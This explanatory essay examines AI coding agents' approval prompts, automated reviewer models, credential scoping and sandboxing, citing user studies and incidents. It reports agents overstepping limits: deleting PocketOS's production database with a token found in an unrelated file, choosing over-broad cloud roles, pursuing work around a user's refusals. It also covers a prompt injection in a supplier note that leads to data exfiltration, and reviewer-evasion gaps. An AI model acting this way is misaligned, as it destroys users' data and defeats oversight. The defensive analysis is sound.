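ShellPlan can check the command that counts Dana's build folders, but it refers the one that deletes them to a person. Many harnesses ask a person much more often. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent is working. A single request to reorganise part of a program can lead to dozens of prompts. Claude Code's Manual mode prompts users before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

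Asking Dana to approve the `find` command protects her files only if she sees what is about to run, understands what it will do, and refuses if that isn't what she wants. She has to do all three every time a harmful command comes up, usually while she is busy with something else.

### Commands without their effects

Dana can see the whole `find` line in the prompt, which is usually enough to know what will run. But Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* that the text a person approves can differ from what the harness executes.

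Understanding the command is harder. The line doesn't show which folders match, or that a folder can count as old even if the compiler rewrote its files this morning. To find out, Dana would have to run the search with `-print` and check the dates of the files in each folder, which would mean doing most of the chore herself.

Of the 105 reports that Zhong and colleagues linked to problems with the user's approval, 80 involved actions that the harness ran without asking, typically because the user had switched to a mode that approves everything. In 31, a few of which are also among the 80, the prompt gave the user too little information to make an informed decision. The researchers attribute this to prompts showing commands but not their effects on files.

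In their example, a user asks Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex proposes a line of shell code that checks whether the file exists, prints an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement with `sed -i`, and then searches the file for both the old and the new word. The line changes only one word in one file, but the user has to decipher all of it to be sure that is all it does. The prompt also includes an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, which can edit any file the user's account can write to.

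A short command can be just as hard to judge. `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, can run strangers' code much as `npm install` used to. If a malicious package's build script reads the developer's SSH key, which gives access to other computers, the approval prompt still shows only `cargo build`.

People sometimes approve unrequested actions even when the prompt describes them clearly. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the assistant had been asked to do. The prompts described each action in plain language, including any recipient or amount of money. The 34 participants who decided on every action separately approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones (96 of 238). Thirty of the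 34 let the assistant phone the airport, and 12 let it permanently delete an old work timesheet.

Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. A participant may have liked the idea of the phone call, and no real timesheets were at risk. But an agent that goes beyond its task often proposes something that sounds helpful, and a person who understands the proposal may still approve it.

### The 1,053-tester study

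Anthropic published the largest test of whether people refuse dangerous commands in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

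Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and 910 approved it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

The sample is large enough that the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from about 12% to 16%. It is much less certain that developers would behave the same way at their own desks. The testers had no files to lose, and being paid to complete a session gave them a reason to keep clicking. Dana might look harder at a command that deletes her own work. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated tend to be more careful than usual, and the test commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Dana's `find` line looks like exactly what she requested.

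The testers' background also matters, because someone who tests software for a living without writing it may not recognise every dangerous shell command. Anthropic's article calls them professional testers, but the caption of its chart, which Willison reproduces, calls them developers.

Anthropic attributes much of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people who answer many similar prompts stop paying attention to them. The fall from 17% to 5% fits this explanation but could have another cause, because Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the position of the dangerous command. If the command appeared after a set time, for example, testers who clicked through prompts quickly would have answered more of them by then, so the late group would contain more careless people.

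Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Those testers may not have understood the command, or they may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do harm. They may also have treated the prompt as a formality from the start, since most people have been dismissing dialogs for years. Showing fewer prompts would reduce fatigue but might not address these other causes.

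The overall rate is close to the early rate, which suggests that most testers saw the dangerous command fairly early. For a developer who uses an agent all day, 5% may be the more relevant figure, and it is barely higher than the rate at which Claude Code users refuse prompts of any kind.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. In March, Anthropic had put the rate at 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 999 of 1,000 commands are harmless, someone who judges every one correctly approves 99.9% of them. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because the agents may have proposed fewer objectionable commands.

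Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, so they don't simply approve whatever the agent puts in front of them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do before it starts. Dana can compare it with what she wanted and see that a step is missing or unnecessary without knowing how `find` counts days.

The gap between 39% and 3% probably overstates the difference in attention. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, and a plan contains many choices a user might want to change, whereas users have no reason to object to most single commands. Still, plans are probably easier to reject because they arrive less often than commands, they are written for people to read, and users expect to revise them.

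Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of the active command-line users have written allow rules for shell commands. Anthropic cites these figures to support auto mode, which it sells. But Zhong and colleagues similarly concluded from their reports that too many uninformative prompts lead people to stop answering them individually.

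### Five dangerous commands in 5,000

Suppose an agent asks Dana about 5,000 commands and five of them are dangerous. If she refuses dangerous commands at the testers' overall rate of 13.6%, she stops 0.68 on average, and about 4.3 still run. At the late-session rate of 5%, about 4.75 run.

One dangerous command may be enough to destroy her files, so she wants to stop all five. If she judges each independently, her chance of doing that is 0.136^5, or about one in 21,000. To have an even chance, she would need an 87% chance of refusing each one.

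Five in 5,000 is ten times the rate assumed earlier for Dana's agent, one harmful command in 10,000. At that lower rate, the chance that at least one harmful command runs in 5,000 is about 39% without approval prompts and about 35% if Dana refuses 13.6% of the harmful commands. At ten seconds per prompt, she would spend almost 14 hours to get this small improvement.

The calculation assumes that Dana is equally likely to refuse every dangerous command, but Dana would be more likely to stop `rm -rf ~` than a dangerous Python script with a harmless name. The average also hides differences between people. If one member of a team reads every command and the other six approve everything, the team would also refuse about 14% of dangerous commands, but the approval step would not protect those six.

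### Displaying the consequences

If people approve harmful actions because they can't see the effects, a better display should help. Hossain and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 80 volunteers who reviewed an agent's proposed actions. The actions involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, not shell commands.

In their main example, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice lines into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only this last step has no reason to object.

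The researchers assigned 20 people to each of four displays. The first was a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. The second added the exact details passed to the tool, such as the file and the recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the log but connected the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, which was that the attachment came from raw invoice lines and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It didn't state whether this broke the user's rule. Each person made 12 decisions, six about harmless proposals and six about unsafe ones, for 960 decisions in all.

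| Display | Unsafe proposals approved (of 120) | Harmless proposals approved (of 120) | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Details, instructions and log | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged by consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

The display of consequences more than halved the number of unsafe proposals people approved, compared with the conventional prompt. Most of the improvement came from the additional information, since the plain log alone reduced unsafe approvals from 66 to 39.

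It is less clear whether arranging the same facts by consequence helps. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that this arrangement lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true difference, runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so the arrangement may have made no difference or even done slight harm. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each display.

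Reviewers took longer to decide with the better, more detailed displays. The median decision took 33.2 seconds with the display of consequences, about five seconds less than with the log but twice as long as with the conventional prompt. Reviewers also found both detailed displays considerably more demanding than the conventional prompt.

The volunteers knew more about each proposal than Anthropic's testers did. They also saw many more unsafe ones, which made up half the proposals and gave them good reason to be suspicious. Even with the conventional prompt, they refused 45% of unsafe proposals, more than three times the testers' rate. The tasks and people were different, so the comparison proves little. But a person is probably less alert after seeing 999 harmless commands than after catching an attack.

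If these rates did carry over to Dana's 5,000 commands, she would approve an average of 1.2 of the five dangerous ones with the display of consequences, compared with 2.75 with the conventional prompt. She would also spend about 46 hours on the prompts and refuse around 700 harmless commands. Nobody would work like this for long, so the display is more promising for a few decisions a day than for every command.

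A harness also has to determine the consequences before it can display them. The volunteers saw correct statements the researchers had prepared. In a separate test, the monitor meant to produce such statements detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It also depended on complete records of what each tool did, which a harness rarely has for a shell command.

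For Dana's cleanup, a useful display would list each matching folder with its size and the date of its newest file, so she would notice this morning's build at once. The harness could produce the list by running the search part of the `find` line without the deletion. `python3 setup.py` has no similar trial run, since the only general way to find out what a program does is to run it somewhere it can do no harm.

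### What developers report

Two surveys from this autumn asked developers how they handle approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved them by default. 33.6% also said they had become less careful over time.

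People probably overestimate their own care, so these figures don't contradict Anthropic's much lower refusal rate. Someone can also read a command carefully without recognising that it is dangerous. The interviews are more helpful on why attention fades. One practitioner said they worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent. A third described generating code without reading it when a deadline was three hours away.

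Among practitioners, 76.6% reported checking requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 63.6% did so for unexpected requests. Nearly a quarter would never let an agent delete anything. Practitioners also considered whether they could undo an action, so Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse it, with stronger warnings for actions that can't be reversed.

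This selective attention makes sense, but someone who reads closely only when a prompt mentions deletion will miss a deletion inside a script with a harmless name, or one they permanently allowed when an earlier prompt offered not to ask again. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, since someone may have clicked "allow" 20 times because they were tired or in a hurry. If a harness turns those clicks into a standing permission, it will run later commands without asking, on the basis of careless approvals.

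Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about reviewing code and approving actions. About half (105) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action, such as running destructive commands or reading sensitive files, without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. That difference could easily be due to chance.

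So we can't tell much about how someone handles an agent's commands from how carefully they review its code. One reason may be that colleagues can see the code later and hold the developer responsible for it, while often nothing in the finished code shows what a command did.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful about approving actions either. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. Perhaps people who give their agents more freedom also follow the news about them more closely, since hearing about an accident is unlikely to make anyone careless. The survey gives little reason to think that warnings alone would solve the problem.

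Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of a file before and after a change, were an exception. They were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. These developers may simply be more careful, but Wu and colleagues suggest that diffs help by giving a person something concrete to check. Like the display in Hossain's experiment, a diff shows the effect of an action.

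### What happens after a refusal

Suppose Dana notices the problem and refuses the `find` line. The harness reports her refusal to the model, which still has the task of freeing disk space. The model might respond with a question about what she would prefer, or it might propose a short Python program that deletes the same folders. Dana meant to rule out deleting those folders by any method, but her refusal applied only to the `find` command.

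One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues refused several requests from Codex, after which the agent stopped asking but continued the work. The practitioner concluded that the agent had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether the new approach still respected them. The agent may have found an acceptable alternative, which is what people usually want after a refusal.

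Salerno and colleagues propose that harnesses let users specify which of the two kinds of refusal they mean. Dana could then reject only this command, or forbid deleting any folder that contains recently changed files. The harness could easily enforce the first. To enforce the second, something would again have to determine what each later command does, unless the operating system blocked the deletions.

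### Approving a command or reviewing a script

Like Dana at her prompt, the colleagues who reviewed `clean-builds.sh` had to see what would run, understand it, and refuse it if it was wrong. But they had time to test the script and could send it back for changes, so their review was more like judging a plan, which users reject 39% of the time, than answering a permission prompt.

Because one review covers every later run, the reviewers also avoid the fatigue of approving 50 requests in a row. The tester study suggests that avoiding fatigue wouldn't be enough, because most testers approved the dangerous command early in the session too. The reviewers need to use the extra time to test the script, since they may miss the problem when reading it, even if they are alert.

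Script review probably does better than the testers' 13.6%, but no comparable study measures how often script reviewers catch a dangerous line. Atlassian's reviewers approved a script that deleted 883 sites, even though they weren't answering a stream of prompts.

Yan's experiment is another reason not to assume that people decide better in advance. Before the simulated day began, 35 participants wrote standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision. They were later asked about 199 unrequested actions and approved 133 of them. Overall, they let through 60% of unrequested actions, compared with 40% for people who decided on each action separately. Both groups felt equally in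 control.

Yan can't explain why the rule writers approved so much at the prompt. The high share of "ask" rules is easier to understand, because "delete something" covers both an old build folder and a family's photographs, and few people would want the same rule for both. Approving a script is a much narrower decision. Dana's colleagues only had to decide whether these lines should delete these folders, not whether an agent may delete files in general.

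People can also grow tired of reviewing scripts. If an agent writes 40 new scripts a day and asks Dana to approve each one, she is again answering repeated prompts, with more text to read in each. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% of developers agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code that agents produce.

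## Letting a second model approve commands

If people can't read every command closely, a harness can use a second model to approve or reject commands for them. Anthropic and OpenAI introduced such automated reviewers in spring 2026.

### From prompts to automated review

The companies were partly reacting to how users avoided approval prompts. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that Codex users switched to Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox, or wrote very broad allow rules. Within OpenAI, a sizeable minority had allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently allowed `codex exec --yolo`, which starts another Codex agent with no approvals or sandbox. Prompts also make long unattended runs impractical, because an agent that needs permission overnight has to wait until someone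 is there to give it.

Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and opened it to all users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. According to Claude Code's current documentation, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode on every plan. Runs without a user present and sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law still start in Manual mode.

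OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April, and users have to turn it on. Codex runs most commands inside a sandbox without asking for approval. When it asks to go beyond the sandbox, a second model reviews the request instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so users had to deal with three requests instead of 720.

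If Dana lets Codex write to `~/projects`, her `find` command can delete the build folders without review because it never leaves the sandbox. Claude Code's auto mode skips review for read-only actions, most edits inside the project, and commands that match a narrow allow rule. It sends nearly all other shell commands to the reviewer.

### What the reviewer decides

Anthropic's reviewer checks whether an action could do lasting damage or affect something outside the trusted environment, and whether the user authorised it. By default, the trusted environment is the working folder and the remote Git repositories configured for it when the session started. In one case inside Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and the reviewer blocked the attempt. In another, a user asked for read-only access to billing data,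 and Claude chose a role with full control of the cloud account. The reviewer blocked that because the user had asked for much less.

A user can lift some blocks by explicitly asking for the action. In Anthropic's example, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared Git branch, but "force-push this branch" does. Other blocks, such as the one on sending secrets to an outside service, stay in place whatever the user says. To go ahead, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

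Dana asked the agent to remove build folders older than 30 days, and the `find` command appears to do that, so the reviewer would probably allow it. The reviewer would then miss the mistake about folder dates, which isn't visible in either her request or the command.

When Claude Code sends an action to the reviewer, it includes the user's messages, the project's `CLAUDE.md` and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations, which could persuade the reviewer to approve a bad command, and the output of earlier commands, which might contain a stranger's instructions. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel a job called `abc123` and Dana never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it.

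Codex's reviewer receives command output and the agent's visible messages, and it can run its own read-only checks. This gives it more evidence, but it also means that text written by strangers can reach it.

The reviewer also enforces limits stated in conversation, such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the transcript each time, so a limit can be lost if compaction removes the message that stated it. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen.

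### Two stages and two kinds of error

A reviewer can block a harmless action or miss a dangerous one, and making it stricter usually reduces misses but increases needless blocks. Anthropic tries to limit both errors with two stages. In the first, the model gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is told to block if in doubt. If it clears the action, the command runs. Otherwise, the same model reviews the action again, reasoning step by step before deciding.

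Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| | Ordinary actions blocked (of 10,000) | Overeager actions missed (of 52) | Synthetic data leaks missed (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can overturn a block but can't add one, so it can only add misses, but it cut needless blocks from about 850 to 40. Auto mode would hardly be usable without it, because Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At the first stage's rate of 8.5%, an agent would reach 20 needless blocks after about 235 ordinary actions on average, and Dana would be answering prompts again. At the 0.4% rate with both stages, it would take about 5,000 actions.

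The ordinary actions came from the work of Anthropic's own employees. The overeager actions were also real, but the 17% miss rate reflects only nine misses among 52 actions, and its 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each of these actions or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed. The synthetic leaks were attempts to send out confidential data, many of them disguised.

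In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (pull request), the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but no version it tried did more good than harm. The March figures are for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The default reviewer is now Sonnet 5, whose rates may differ.

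OpenAI reports a similar balance for Codex, whose reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. The first figure is hard to interpret because, if users approve nearly everything, the reviewer may have been right to refuse some of the requests they approved.

### Dana's 5,000 commands with a reviewer

Suppose again that an agent proposes 5,000 commands, five of them dangerous, and that Anthropic's March rates apply. The reviewer would block about 20 safe commands (4,995 × 0.004) and miss about one dangerous command (5 × 0.17 = 0.85). The first stage alone would miss only 0.33 dangerous commands on average, but it would block about 425 safe ones. If Dana answered the prompts herself and did as well as Anthropic's testers, about 4.3 dangerous commands would run.

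If the reviewer judges each command independently, its chance of stopping all five harmful ones is 0.83^5, or about 39%, compared with one in 21,000 for Dana. If only one command in 10,000 is harmful, the chance that at least one harmful command runs among 5,000 is about 8% with the reviewer, 35% with Dana, and 39% with no review.

A needless block usually does little harm, because the harness gives the agent the reason for the block and the agent normally finds another way. But only about four of the 24 blocks in this example would involve a dangerous command. If Dana reviewed the blocked actions to decide which to allow, she would mostly see false alarms, and she might become as careless with that list as people are with approval prompts.

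### The August comparisons

In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands shown to its testers, while the testers refused 13.6%. Auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted.

The testers caught few of the commands that the reviewer missed. Of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, they refused only six, or about 5%. Having both check every command would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked (137 of 937), so the commands that got past the reviewer were apparently harder for people to catch too.

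The 89% is weak evidence of how well the reviewer catches less obvious mistakes, because the test used clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the test included. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this test, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live service's database. Harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

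Anthropic's safety pipeline had already flagged all of these sessions for review, and they came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Because a pipeline of this kind should pick out suspicious sessions, the share of all auto mode sessions that end in serious harm is probably far lower than 2.4%.

The selection could also distort the comparison. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, with serious harm in ten of each, and the pipeline flags all of the harmful ones. If it also flags 149 harmless manual sessions and 407 harmless auto mode sessions, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm is 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, even though the two modes are equally safe. There is no evidence that this happened, but Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so we can't rule it out. People may also choose different modes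 for different kinds of work. On the other hand, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which gives an agent more chances to do harm and makes their lower figure more impressive.

### Vague requests and hidden code

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test that deliberately used vague requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes giving 128 tasks to Claude Sonnet 4.6, such as cancelling "my stale job" when other people's jobs had similar names. The agent attempted 142 actions that affected something the user hadn't authorised, and auto mode allowed 115 of them (81.0%).

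Of those 115, 51 never reached the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Most of these files were lists that stood in for a real storage system, so an edit counted as a deletion, but in most projects editing such a list would delete nothing. But the reviewer also allowed 64 of the 91 unsafe actions that did reach it (70.3%), and it blocked 22 of 69 safe ones (31.9%). Ji and colleagues caution that their results aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. If Dana's requests were all this vague, the reviewer would allow three or four of her five dangerous commands instead of one.

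Even with a precise request, the reviewer may not know what a command does. The command `make clean` runs whatever a project's Makefile defines as cleaning, which could mean deleting the build folder or the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 682 tasks in which the obvious way to do the job could cause harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks without any approval and in 14.8% with auto mode. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash and the reviewer was GPT-5.6 Luna, so the result is more informative about auto mode's design than about the product people normally use.

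The researchers propose a system called Caper, which runs a command before the reviewer decides whether to approve it. Caper saves a snapshot of the agent's container, a closed environment with no network access, and runs the command there. It then gives the reviewer a short report of which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. If the reviewer refuses, Caper restores the snapshot. This reduced harm to 6.7% of the same tasks.

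In another test, the user asked the agent to run a tool with harmful code hidden inside it. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. Without the report, Caper's reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins because it couldn't tell them apart from the dangerous tasks. With the report, it blocked 1.0% of them, and the share of dangerous tasks that caused harm fell from 17.6% to 7.8%.

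The approach works best for commands like Dana's, which only change local files. Caper can't fully test a command that needs the network, and an attacker could write a program that runs harmlessly in the trial and does damage later. The researchers didn't test such attacks.

### One fallible model judging another

An automated reviewer can fail in the same way as the agent it checks. In Claude Code, both are usually Claude models. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps them from influencing the reviewer, but if both models misread "clean up the PR" in the same way, the command runs without Dana seeing it. An approval prompt would at least have shown her the command.

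The counterargument is that tired people miss more dangerous commands than the reviewing model does. The testers approved 910 dangerous commands, compared with 116 that auto mode allowed. Anthropic also reduced the reviewer's miss rate on synthetic attacks from 12% to 7% after adversarial testing by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company.

This reply is convincing for people who click through prompts or skip them, but much less so for someone who reads and understands every command. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for such a person. Willison points out that 11% of the testers' dangerous commands still got through. He would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could do harm.

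Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. In auto mode, a user can set ask rules for the commands they want to review and leave the rest to the second model. These rules match text, so they can miss the same command written differently. For example, a rule for `git push` doesn't catch `git -C shop push`, which does the same thing from another folder.

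## What a command can reach: permissions, credentials and sandboxes

Filters, approval prompts and automated reviewers try to keep harmful commands from running. When one gets past them, the damage depends on what it can reach. The expected loss combines the two:

expected loss = chance of harm × size of the loss

Suppose an agent runs 5,000 commands for Dana, each with a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, and every harmful command destroys everything it can reach. On average, the agent will run half a harmful command. If replacing all the files in Dana's account would take her 400 hours, her expected loss is 200 hours. A reviewer that stops 83% of harmful commands, as Anthropic's did with overeager actions in March, cuts this to 34 hours. If the commands are instead confined to `~/projects`, where she might need four hours to redo work she hasn't stored anywhere else, her expected loss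 is two hours without a reviewer. With both protections, it is about 20 minutes.

The hours in this calculation are invented, and they don't account for secrets that a command could read. The calculation also keeps the number of commands fixed, although someone who trusts the limits may let the agent run many more. Still, a limit on access works even when nobody recognises that a command is harmful.

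### Least privilege

Least privilege is the principle that a process should get only the access its task needs. To delete old build folders, a process has to run a few standard programs, read the folders in `~/projects` and delete some of them. It doesn't need Dana's photographs, her SSH keys or the network. An agent running as Dana can access all of these anyway, because the kernel gives every program she starts the same access.

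Reviewers can list the access that a vetted script such as `clean-builds.sh` needs, because its text doesn't change, and an administrator can run it with only that access. Nobody can make such a list for a command the model hasn't written yet. The next command might install a package, which requires network access and permission to write outside the project.

Zhong and colleagues found that access rules fixed in advance contributed to 130 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files. Some rules allowed too much. Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let agents write anywhere in the project, and agents with such access overwrote credential files and changed the editor's security settings. Other rules were so strict that people switched them off. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

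### What a rule for Python allows

An allow rule lets a command run without asking the user first, but it doesn't change what the process can reach. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written at least one allow rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, such as Python or Node (which runs JavaScript). If all three figures are shares of active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who had written a shell rule had written one of these very broad ones.

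An interpreter runs whatever program text it receives. The rule `Bash(python:*)` matches any command that begins with `python`, including this one:

```
python -c "import shutil; shutil.rmtree('/home/dana')"
```

The `-c` option makes Python run the text that follows, and `shutil.rmtree` deletes a folder and everything in it. A deny rule for `rm` wouldn't stop this command, because Python deletes the files itself. Python can also read a key, send it to another computer, or start a shell and run any other command. Allowing `python` therefore allows almost anything Dana's account can do.

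People probably write interpreter rules for convenience, for example to run tests without a prompt each time. A rule for one exact test command would be safer, but it stops matching when the agent words the command differently. Auto mode suspends interpreter rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

### Rules about consequences

Most people care less about which program runs than about what happens to their files, money and private information. In Yan's August 2026 experiment with a simulated day of actions, people who wrote standing rules about such consequences blocked fewer unrequested actions than people who decided on each action separately. For a third group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant.

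| Method | Participants | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 34 | 60% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Model screens actions first | 44 | 54% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

People who wrote rules saw seven fewer prompts than people who decided every action, but writing the rules took time, and the 13 seconds they saved overall could easily be due to chance.

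Most of the rules were "ask" rules, but the few that set the decision in advance worked better. "Never" rules blocked 31 unrequested actions and "allow" rules let 15 run, so together they stopped about two thirds of the actions they covered. The people who chose "never" may have been more cautious to begin with. Yan also assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, which weakens the comparison between groups.

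Rules of this kind would be hard to apply to a shell. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into categories by their descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have stopped. A shell tool belongs in every category, because a command can spend money, send information, delete files or read private ones. A rule against deletion would therefore have to block the whole tool, or something would have to work out what each command does.

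Software might instead work out the permissions a task needs. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let users control an agent's permissions. Five of them predict the permissions from the user's request or other context, and another, MiniScope, calculates the smallest set of privileges required. None of the 21 fully met all three of the review's criteria: little effort from the user, formally defined policies, and enforcement that doesn't rely on a model.

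### A token for domain names

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Founder Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, reports that the agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the company's staging environment, it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.

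The agent searched for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then used `curl`, a program that sends web requests, to pass the token and the volume's ID to Railway, and the database was gone within nine seconds.

Crane had created the token to add and remove domain names and didn't know it could also delete storage. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains that it was an account token, the most powerful kind. Railway also offers tokens limited to a single workspace or project, which contradicts Crane's claim that every token had full power. Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

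A project token might not have protected the database either. According to Abdelwahab, the narrower tokens limit where their holder can act, and a project token can cover just one environment. He doesn't mention a token restricted to certain operations, such as changing domain names. If Crane needed to manage domains for the live service, the token would have needed access to the same environment as the live database.

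The agent's prompt included a rule against destructive Git commands that the user hadn't requested, but the agent still deleted the database. When Crane asked for an explanation, it quoted this rule and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of what led to the command.

Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they appeared to have been deleted with it. Crane restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday he helped rental firms reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while customers were arriving to collect cars. Railway turned out to have separate disaster backups. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane, who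 announced the recovery on Sunday.

NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends starting an agent with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. Ideally, a separate program issues short-lived tokens on demand, so that no long-lived token sits in a file where an agent can find it. The PocketOS agent would then have received a staging token for its staging task and could not have accessed the token for domain names.

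### How Landlock confines a process

A sandbox lets the operating system enforce narrower limits on a command than those of the user's account. One example is Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel. *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) describes three steps for using it, which a harness can carry out before it starts the shell.

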